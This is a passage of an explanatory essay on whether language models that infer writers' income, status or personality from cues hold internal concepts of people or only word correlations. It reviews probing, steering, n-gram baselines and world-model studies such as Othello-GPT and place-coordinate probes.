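# Do language models that infer personal attributes hold concepts of people, or only correlations between words?

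## What would count as a concept rather than a correlation?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Companies train them on huge amounts of human writing, and the resulting models can often infer things a writer never stated, such as gender, age, schooling or income. Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when it infers these correctly. It may hold something like a concept of the person, or it may only have learned which words go with which labels. The answer matters for privacy and fair treatment, because a chatbot with a concept of its user could tailor every later reply to it, including replies on subjects where the user revealed nothing.

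Take a user who writes: "laundromat card reader is down again and i don't get paid till friday. can i wash two work shirts in the sink and have them dry by 6am?" The message contains no sum of money and no word like "poor". Suppose someone asks a model to guess the writer's income, and it correctly answers "low".

On the surface reading, the model has learned that "laundromat" and "don't get paid till" often appear near words like "broke" and "overdraft", and it links each phrase separately to the answer "low income". Nothing inside the model connects the phrases with each other. On the user-model reading, the laundromat, the wait for payday and the early shift all feed one internal variable for roughly how much money the writer has, and the model goes on to use that variable. (Statisticians call an unobserved property that helps determine what they observe a latent variable.) If the conversation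 turned to a toothache, the same variable would make the model more likely to mention a low-cost clinic. On the stereotype reading, there is also a single variable, but it describes a group's reputation. The model has absorbed what people write about laundromat customers and applies it to this one, so it would also infer a low income for a well-paid consultant whose washing machine had broken down.

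The laundromat and the payday are cues, meaning anything in a text that hints at an attribute. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) lists cues as ordinary as electric cars, the choice between brewed tea and a latte, and favourite bands. Cues are also less reliable than they seem. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in language models, drew 140 candidate cues from a database of common-sense associations and asked people which group each one suggested. It kept only 60, and dropped race entirely because the annotators could not agree on its cues. This check measures what people associate with a group, which may differ from how its members live, so a model can match the cues perfectly and still have learned only what people believe about the group.

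### The tools

All three readings start from next-token prediction, the task the model is trained on. Given "i don't get paid till", a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), perhaps 30 percent to "friday" and next to nothing to "giraffe". Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across a vast body of text, which doesn't need to be labeled with what the writers earn.

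As the model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer, often thousands of numbers long. These numbers are called activations. Each list draws on the text that came before, so the list at the word "friday" also reflects the laundromat.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for low income, a researcher records the list of activations, h, for each of many messages whose writers' incomes are known, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for low earners and low for everyone else. If the probe also works on new messages, the activations contain information about the writer's income.

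In steering, a researcher changes the model's activations and observes the effect on its output. The researcher picks a direction v, often one found by a probe, and replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Steering towards "low income" while the model answers a question about holidays might make it recommend campsites instead of hotels. Ablation instead removes the direction from the activations, replacing h with h − (h·v)v for a v of length one. If the model still recommends campsites to the writer of the laundromat message after ablation, the recommendation did not depend on that direction.

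Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes an early case of both reading and steering a model's internal state. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of the model's 4,096 internal numbers tracked whether a review was favourable and predicted good or bad ratings with 92 percent accuracy. By holding that number at its maximum or minimum, the researchers controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaint.

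An n-gram is a run of n words or characters ("paid till friday" is a word 3-gram). An n-gram baseline is a classifier that uses only how often each n-gram occurs, with no language model. If it identifies low earners as accurately as a probe does, the probe's score is weak evidence that the language model inferred anything.

### Form, parrots and writers

The debate over whether a text-trained model could hold anything beyond word patterns predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) defined form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that match an expression e with a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker wants to convey, and understanding as recovering i from e. They argued that a system trained only on text can't learn this pairing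 from any amount of data, because the data contain only expressions.

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers on separate islands chat through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns to predict how one of them answers the other, and eventually cuts in and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

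That reply is out of date, since current chatbots give usable advice on such things. The argument of principle also no longer applies to many chatbots. Bender and Koller aimed it at systems trained only to predict strings and exempted those that get other signals, and developers now routinely train chatbots on images, human ratings and checked answers as well. Even in the octopus story, the octopus has learned how one particular islander writes. A variable that separates people who write as if short of money from people who do not could arise in the same way, from form alone, even if nothing tied it to actual money.

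Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) addressed the user more directly in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that human readers build a partial model of whoever wrote the text, even a stranger, but that a language model produces text without any communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind. They called such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

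Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that the sentence about stitching can be read in two ways. It may describe the task of producing words according to their statistics. Models do perform this task, but that leaves open how they do it. Or it may describe the algorithm, as drawing at random from a giant look-up table of stored patterns. A look-up table cannot go beyond its entries, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Later evidence counts against this second reading, because models handle inputs that no stored list could have covered. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned a board game from lists of moves.

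Someone who thinks language models only parrot text could fall back on the claim that they use approximate look-up, sorting similar inputs into buckets and answering by bucket. Yetman replies that the buckets are then representations. If a model puts "laundromat", "payday" and "6am shift" from the laundromat message into one bucket, and that bucket shapes its answer, the surface reading becomes one of the other two readings.

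Andreas took the opposite view from Bender and her co-authors. He argued that models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations causally affect what the model writes. To show how this could happen, he trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, each containing ten propositions and written by a single unnamed author. Some authors believed the propositions in a list A, some those in a different list B, and some everything in both. A linear probe identified the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

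The 98 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the lists are equally long and do not overlap, an author who believes both will stick to one list for five propositions in a row only about one time in sixteen, so a simple tally of the propositions so far would also identify the author about 98 percent of the time. The intervention is better evidence, because a tally kept outside the network could not have changed what the network wrote. Andreas described the findings in real models as narrow slices useful for specific tasks, all of them in English.

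### Four tests

Mutual information measures exactly how strongly X and Y are correlated: I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the average surprise in learning X and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that a person's heart rate "represents" excitement by the same standard, but many philosophers require more of a representation. Baker and colleagues distinguish an internal state that only carries information from one whose information is useful to the system, one that holds the information in a usable format, and one that the system uses.

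To count as having a concept of a person, a model should pass four tests. First, a researcher should be able to read the attribute more accurately from the model's activations than from the wording of the text. Second, different cues to the attribute should affect the same internal variable. Third, the model's behaviour should depend on that variable. Fourth, direct statements about the person should override the value the model inferred from cues.

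To give the comparison with the wording a reference point, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that simple inputs already reach the floor, the best score the full input allows the ceiling, and the gap between them the headroom. A probe should be judged by the share of the headroom it recovers, (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor). On two sets of data from human cells, probes of a gene-activity model scored 0.81 and 0.57, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes had recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57 and 52 percent. Garg also re-examined probes that separate true statements from false ones. For sentences comparing the size of two numbers, n-grams alone reached 97 to 99 percent, so a high probe score there shows very little. Yet probes trained on those sentences still scored 97 percent on statements about Spanish–English translation, where the n-gram classifier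 scored at chance. When the floor is close to the ceiling, then, a probe's score on that data can't show whether the model holds a concept.

To find out whether different cues lead to one variable, researchers need texts that differ in little besides the cue. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes matched five-turn dialogues in which the assistant's turns stay fixed while the user's turns contain implicit hints (food, hobbies, cultural references), neutral filler, or an outright statement of the demographic group. If different cues do lead to one variable for income, a probe trained to detect income from remarks about laundry should also work on remarks about holidays. If it fails, it probably learned to detect remarks about laundry instead of income.

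Steering and ablation test whether a model's behaviour depends on a representation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) includes this dependence in its definition: part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the models it tested met several requirements for having concepts but failed those concerning causality. The change in behaviour also has to fit the content of the concept. Yetman makes a comparison with a street map, which a person could use to soak up spilled milk without using it as a map. Steering a model towards "low income" should change its advice about shirts, teeth and holidays in the ways that having less money would, rather than just garble its output.

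The last test is whether the model represents the person or only the group. Suppose the writer of the laundromat message adds, "I'm a consultant on £150,000, my machine at home is broken and payday is Friday." A variable about this individual should change, and later answers should change with it, whereas a variable that holds only the group's reputation should stay about the same. An initial guess from group frequencies doesn't prove stereotyping, since a careful human with only the first message would guess the same way. But a system of separate word links could also react to "£150,000" as one more phrase, so passing the test is evidence of a concept only if the new statement changes the same variable that the mention of the laundromat had set.

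The correct guess about the laundromat message passes none of these tests. An n-gram classifier could have made it. The guess relied on one set of cues, and success with one kind of cue is weak evidence of success with another. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Llama 3.1 identified Black users 99.4 percent of the time when they stated their race, 14.5 percent of the time from dialect, and less than 2 percent of the time from the context of a conversation. Because the guess answered a direct question about income, it doesn't show whether income affects the model's advice on shirts. The writer also said nothing that could have contradicted the guess.

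### Targets without a physical fact

Socioeconomic status (SES), a person's position in terms of income, education and occupation, makes this harder because researchers cannot measure it directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts it with height. Measurements with a ruler contain errors, but if the errors are unbiased, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. SES is a construct, an abstraction that researchers infer from things they can observe, and each way of inferring it requires assumptions. A researcher who uses income i as a stand-in for status s might assume that s = i, that i = 4s², or that income varies randomly around status, but cannot tell from income data alone which assumption is right.

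Two health studies from China show how much a person's socioeconomic status (SES) can depend on how it is measured. In *The mediating roles of physical exercise and social-psychological stress*, researchers gave each person 1 to 5 points for income, 1 to 4 for education and 1 to 4 for occupation, then divided the totals into five levels. In *Network analysis of hope, medical coping, and self-deficiency*, they averaged standardised scores for income, education and urban or rural residence, and left out occupation. Two graduates with the same pay and the same kind of job, one in a village and one in a city, would have equal status under the points system but different status under the average. Scholars have not settled on one definition either. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* describes how they have understood SES as power and prestige, then as a composite of resources, then partly as how people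 see their own position. It also reports more recent advice in psychology and public health to drop the composites and study income, education or occupation separately.

The points system is a sum, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. A probe trained on SES labels could therefore score very well by adding together income, education and occupation, even if the model encoded them in three unrelated places and had no variable for status. The construct would then exist in the probe rather than in the model. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to intervene by steering the supposed status variable and checking whether the model's predictions about schooling, work and money all shift together.

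Personality raises the same problem, and there are fewer outside facts to check an inference against. Payslips and certificates can confirm income and education, but psychologists usually measure a trait such as extraversion by asking people to rate statements about themselves and combining the answers. Much of the evidence for the trait is therefore a pattern in responses to language, which is the material a language model learns from. A model that reproduces the pattern may have a concept of outgoing people, or it may only have learned which questionnaire answers go together.

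## Why would predicting the next word require a model of the writer?

Different kinds of people use words at different rates, so a system that could tell writers apart would predict their next words better. This is the main reason to expect next-token prediction to produce a model of the writer.

### A mixture of writers

Suppose a body of text comes from writers of several types, and call the type z. The best possible prediction is then

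P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | z, text) · P(z | text),

where the sum runs over the types. The first factor is how a writer of type z would continue the text. The second is how likely it is that such a writer produced the text so far. A predictor that never updates the second factor loses accuracy wherever the types differ in vocabulary.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all messages come from writers who are short of money. Suppose also that "laundromat" is four times as common in their messages as in everyone else's, that "don't get paid till" is twice as common, and that the two phrases occur independently within each group. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by both ratios, so the odds that a message containing both phrases came from a writer who is short of money are 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.889.

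Suppose the next word is "overdraft" with probability 0.02 in the first group and 0.005 in the second. The best estimate of that probability for this writer is 0.889 × 0.02 + 0.111 × 0.005, or about 0.0183. Without the inference about the writer, it would be 0.0125, the average of the two groups.

Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Inferring the writer's group lowers the penalty by about 0.55 bits if "overdraft" comes next and raises it by less than 0.01 bits if it doesn't. On average, the penalty falls by only 0.0017 bits per prediction for this one word. But many other words also differ in frequency between the groups, and the same estimate of the writer helps to predict all of them for the rest of the message.

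The online essay *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* makes this argument for personality, saying that language models infer preferences well because doing so is "so useful for modeling text written by specific authors". It also proposes training a model on questionnaire answers tagged with each respondent's ID number, then measuring how much each additional answer raises the probability of the correct ID, which is P(z | text) where the type z is a single person.

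### When a word count does the same job

On a logarithmic scale, multiplying odds becomes addition. For two types A and B and independent cues,

log [P(A | text) / P(B | text)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ n(w) · log [P(w | A) / P(w | B)],

where n(w) is the number of times cue w appears. In the example, "laundromat" adds 2 bits and the payday phrase adds 1, and odds of 2³ are 8 to 1. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of word counts. A simple classifier with those weights therefore gives the same answer as an ideal latent-variable model for every possible message. On data like this, no measurement of accuracy could separate the user-model reading from the surface reading.

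The equivalence covers the guess about the writer, but it doesn't extend to a system that has only direct links from cue words to predicted words. In the example, "overdraft" is 1.36 times as likely as usual after "laundromat" alone and 1.2 times as likely after the payday phrase alone. Multiplying the usual rate by both factors gives 0.0125 × 1.36 × 1.2 = 0.0204, which is higher than the rate among writers who are all short of money. To reach the correct 0.0183, a system must either store a figure for every combination of cues or first pool the cues into one estimate. A network that pools them has an internal variable for the writer's finances, even if a word count could reproduce its value.

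Real text also routinely breaks the independence assumption. A message about a laundromat will probably mention a dryer, whoever wrote it. Suppose both words are four times as common among the poorer writers, but "dryer" only because they write about laundromats more often. Counting both words multiplies 4 by 4 and gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, because "dryer" adds no information once "laundromat" has been counted.

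Context can reverse what a word suggests about the writer. "The card reader is down again at the laundromat I own" probably comes from someone with capital. A word count can't capture this by giving "own" a separate weight, because people also write "I live on my own". It needs a weight for "laundromat" and "own" together, and the two words may be several sentences apart.

An income classifier only outputs an income label, whereas a language model that has estimated the writer's income could also use that estimate to answer a question about toothache. The formula doesn't guarantee that it will, because training reinforces the estimate only where it improves predictions of the training text.

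### Small models with known answers

Nobody knows the correct value of P(z | text) for ordinary text, so researchers have trained small networks on artificial sequences from hidden processes they designed.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the mixture formula to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the 2020 model GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account, z is a concept behind the whole document, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. Each example is evidence about z, so the calculation is the same as in the laundromat example, with more cues. They proved that the weight of a wrong concept shrinks like exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r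 settles at a negative value. This holds if the examples reveal more about the concept than their unnatural arrangement obscures. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly.

They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy on the prompts rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training text came from a single concept or contained every possible token transition at random, so exposure to varied word sequences was not enough. The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training. If the result carries over to people, a model should do worst with kinds of writers that its training text rarely includes. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, which fits the theory poorly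 because an ideal tally of independent evidence would not depend on their order.

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later result that bounds the prediction error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the number of tokens of context. Under that bound, increasing the number of types of writer from a thousand to a million would only double the text needed for the same accuracy.

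Xie and colleagues studied outputs, while Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), part of a group around the psychologist Thomas Griffiths, asked in *Deep de Finetti* what a good predictor's activations should contain. They started from a theorem about sequences whose probability does not depend on the order of their words. Any such sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden z and then drawn every word independently given z. For text of this kind, the mixture formula needs no separate assumption about writers or topics.

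They generated 100-word documents from five topics and trained a transformer on them. A probe of the transformer identified the main topic in 82.8 percent of documents. A classifier with one learned vector per word, and no language model, identified it in 85.8 percent. In the hardest setting, the classifier scored 79.4 percent and the probe 70.5 percent. This is expected, because when word order carries no information, word counts contain all the evidence a document gives about its topic. A control experiment still suggests that the transformer had learned more than a distinct code for each word. Probes did well on documents from the process that generated the transformer's training text, but much worse on documents from other topic models. If the probe had only been sorting word codes, the source of the documents would have mattered little.

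On Wikipedia articles, a probe of GPT-2 Large matched an article's main topic 88.5 percent of the time, against 58.1 percent for an untrained GPT-2. The topics used as correct answers came from a statistical model that uses only word counts, so the score can't show that GPT-2 did more than count words. Zhang and colleagues suggested studying authorship next, since it, like topic, depends little on word order.

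*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) generalizes the argument. A perfect predictor's activations must hold a summary of the text that predicts the next word with the same probabilities as the full text. If a hidden type generated the text, the probability of each type given the text is such a summary. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of points scattered inside one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, a linear probe on the model's activations identified the right rectangle 99.5 percent of the time.

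Another of their experiments used sequences of numbers. A probe on the activations at the tenth number could recover that number and the average of the first ten, but only noisy versions of the other nine. The network had kept the average and discarded most of the information about the individual numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it stores remembered cues. But the theory allows the summary to take different forms. If word order is irrelevant, a table of word counts contains everything needed to predict the next word, and so does an estimate of the writer.

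### Beliefs about a changing state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used sequences in which order does matter. A hidden process moves between states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer keeps a belief state η, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, and updates it after each token x:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1).

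The matrix T(x) holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. For one process with three hidden states, the beliefs an ideal observer could reach form a fractal when plotted. A linear map from the transformer's 64 activations reproduced that fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

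The second process provides stronger evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. No pair of tokens is correlated, so counts of single tokens and pairs don't help predict the third bit. As with "own" and "laundromat", only the combination helps. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token but would matter later. A language model could similarly keep an estimate of a writer's income through a paragraph about the weather.

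Shai and colleagues describe users as separate components of the process that generates training text and say a model has to identify them from context, but they didn't test this. Their experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Ideal beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than a real model has, so the model would have to compress them. In the three-bit process, the beliefs were readable only from all layers together, so a probe of one layer would have missed them. The experiments also didn't establish that the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), interprets attention, the step that moves information between tokens, as the way a transformer builds up these beliefs.

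People differ in many respects at once, and tracking every combination of ten attributes with three values each takes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, while tracking each attribute separately takes 20. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes, with nothing in the data to reveal the separate outputs. Tracking the processes would have taken 242 dimensions jointly and 10 separately. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the networks' activations.

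The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes an observer's beliefs about the hidden parts depend on each other, so tracking each part separately loses information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and used more only later in training. A large language model with the same tendency would represent age and income as separate attributes, more than as types of people such as "pensioner" and "student". However, these networks had only a few layers and were not given sentences to process.

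### How much of the output do n-grams explain?

The opposing case starts from evidence that simple statistics often match a language model's predictions. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built rules that keep some tokens of the context, drop others and allow any token in place of the rest. For example, a rule could use every passage in the training data that has "paid" followed by any token, and count how often "friday" comes next. For contexts of up to seven tokens, there are 378 distinct rules. The best-fitting rule gave the same top prediction as the transformer in 79 percent of cases for a model trained on simple children's stories, and in 68 percent for one trained on Wikipedia.

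Nguyen chose the best rule for each context after seeing the transformer's prediction, and calls the result a description, not an explanation. Whatever selects the right rule could depend on an estimate of the writer. Comparing top predictions also reveals little about whether a model makes such an estimate, because raising the probability of "overdraft" from 0.0125 to 0.0183 would rarely change which word is most likely. A model could therefore infer a great deal about its writers and still agree with n-grams on most top predictions.

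*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 versions of language models, saved at different stages of training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three properties of a word explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the log probability the models gave it: how common it is, its n-gram probability (how likely it is given the few words just before it), and its similarity in meaning to the words before it.

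This is strong evidence that simple regularities account for most of what a language model predicts, but weak evidence against a model of the writer. The test words came from single sentences, which are usually too short to reveal much about who is writing. The inference in the laundromat example shifts a word's probability by about half a bit, while a common word and a rare one can differ by more than ten bits, so even a systematic shift would add very little to the total variance. The similarity measure also averages over all the preceding words, so it could itself pick up a writer's class. As training went on, the models' predictions moved away from the shortest n-grams, and those of larger models moved further.

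### Circles and maps from pairs of words

Word statistics alone can produce orderly internal geometry, which looks like better evidence of a concept than accurate output does. In many language models, for instance, the activations for the twelve months lie in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such shapes from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other. How often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that a system which learns one fixed vector per word from these statistics will place the months on a circle. The same reasoning gives a curved line for historical years and a map-like sheet for places. The predictions also matched the geometry inside large language models. *Hierarchical Concept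 Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to concepts arranged in a hierarchy.

On its face this favours the surface reading, since pairs of words produce the map without any model of the world. But Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the circle survived. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and they carried enough information to restore it. To explain this, the researchers treated the season as a latent variable t that raises or lowers the frequency of many words, which gives

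P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where tᵢ is the time of year at which word i peaks and K depends only on the gap between the two peaks.

The laundromat example has the same structure. With two equally common groups of writers, P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + aᵢaⱼ], where a is the difference between a word's rates in the two groups divided by their sum. For both "laundromat" and "overdraft", a is 0.6, which gives the factor of 1.36 used earlier (1 + 0.6 × 0.6). Differences between writers therefore affect how often words appear together, and a system that learned only from word pairs would pick up that effect. Researchers have found directions for social class in fixed word vectors too. Even if co-occurrence explains a representation, a latent variable may have produced the co-occurrence.

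Fixed vectors don't change with the text at hand. The vector for "laundromat" captures the word's general associations, whoever is using it. Language models do adjust to context. Karkada and colleagues report that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. They don't explain this effect, and an inference about a particular writer would depend on the same kind of processing.

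Still, averaging fixed word vectors over a text can recover a good deal about a character's emotions. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on stories about twelve emotions, written to avoid naming the emotion. The averages ignore word order, yet they ranked a story about a given emotion above a story about another one 84 to 88 percent of the time. They also separated sentences describing pain from closely matched controls about equally well. Reading a character's grief from a language model's activations with similar accuracy would therefore show little beyond what the vocabulary alone reveals. Barenholtz treats the result as a floor, notes that language models keep clear advantages on several tests, and does not address experiments that change the activations and observe the effect on behaviour.

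### From ideal predictors to real models

The mixture formula describes an ideal predictor, and real models fall short of it. If a Bayesian is 0.889 sure that a writer is short of money, the estimates it might hold after the next message, weighted by how likely each one is, must average 0.889. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate it when they learn from examples in a prompt. Limited capacity may also keep a model from matching the ideal, because the weights needed to gain 0.0017 bits could be used instead to predict grammar, facts and everything else.

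The formula fixes a perfect predictor's output probabilities, but many different computations can produce them. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. The linear representations in their trained networks are therefore an empirical finding about how networks learn, and do not follow from optimal prediction alone.

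The formula also doesn't specify what z stands for, and it works just as well if the types are websites. A budgeting forum and a watch collectors' forum differ in vocabulary, and a model could gain most of the available accuracy by estimating which forum a text came from. A probe for income would then score well because income and forum are correlated, even though the model had estimated nothing about the person. Real text leaves this possibility open, whereas Andreas's artificial encyclopedia excluded it by design, since its authors differed only in what they believed.

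Chatbots write replies to the user instead of continuing the user's text. Estimating what the recipient is like helps predict a reply only to the extent that the people who wrote the training dialogues adjusted their replies to the recipient.

Finally, every probability in the formula is a frequency in text. P("laundromat" | short of money) depends on what people who are short of money write, and a model that can't reliably tell their own words from a novelist's version of those words will mix the two. P(z) reflects how much text each group produces, which may be far from its share of the population. The optimal predictor of this text would reproduce those distortions, and its initial estimate of an individual would be based on how text portrays their group.

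## What have board games and maps shown about internal world models?

Researchers developed many of the methods they now use on personal attributes by studying board games and maps, because the facts there are easy to check. A researcher can check a board position or a city's latitude in seconds, but often can't find out what a writer earns to check a model's estimate of it. In games and maps, researchers could look for a world model, meaning an internal representation of the situation behind the text, such as the board position behind a list of moves.

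### A board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to follow every flip since someone played on C4 to tell whether the disc there is black.

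Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each square was one token, and nothing in the data showed that there was a board or that B4 lies next to C4. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the model was trained without games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, about a quarter of the possibilities.

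The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer of the model. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7 percent wrong at the model's best layer. Such a probe could be computing some of the board state itself, but the same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from training.

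The strongest evidence comes from editing the model's activations. The researchers picked one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the other colour, repeating the adjustment at each later layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The predictions had 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the model couldn't have been recalling a continuation from its training data.

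### Why "mine" and "theirs" worked better than black and white

The linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

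A linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, because that requires multiplication. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The colour is then m × t, where +1 means black, but a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of m and t. It can still identify empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that classified all of those correctly and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about 75 percent.

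With the new relative labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as many as the more elaborate method left. Garg later computed baselines for these probes from summaries of the moves that ignore flips, and found that the case for a world model is strongest with the relative labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that these models also learned the layout of the board.

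A probe may therefore fail even when the model encodes the relevant information, because the probe tests for it in different terms. For example, a language model might encode whether a writer can cover this month's bills, and a probe for annual income in pounds could then do badly.

### Coordinates in the names of places

Othello-GPT learned nothing but Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map in Llama-2, a family of general language models. They fed in the names of almost 40,000 places around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then chose the weights W that minimise

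‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A holds the activations, Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and λ penalises large weights to limit overfitting. On places the probe had not seen, the coordinates it predicted from the largest model had an R² of 0.91. The figure was 0.86 for places in the United States and only 0.36 for places in New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection to their own result that a probe could score well even if the model had no map, only a separate feature for each country. The probe could multiply the "is in France" feature by the latitude of France, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. It would put every French town in the middle of France. The geography would then be in the probe rather than the model, which is the same problem as with probes for socioeconomic status.

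To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out, then tested them on places in that country. A probe that relied on recognizing each country would have learned no coordinates for the missing one. They measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. It rose from 0.121 to 0.188 when an American state was left out, and from 0.262 to 0.433, close to random guessing, when a New York borough was.

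When a country was left out of the probes' training data, the probes tended to place it in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features of its own, and noted that broader groupings could produce the same pattern. For example, a feature for "Scandinavia" would lead a probe trained without Norway to place Norwegian towns closer to Sweden. Karkada and colleagues found that word co-occurrence can also produce a map-like layout.

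The evidence that the model uses such features is better for time than for space. Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model to different fixed values while the model completed sentences about when a song, film or book was written, and the decade it predicted changed. But the model could have learned the date of a famous song in training. It usually has no prior information about a user who writes about a laundromat, so it has to infer the user's income from the message.

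### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can score well on probes and make legal moves yet have a poor world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random represents nothing about the board, but more than 99 percent of its moves are legal because a column is rarely full.

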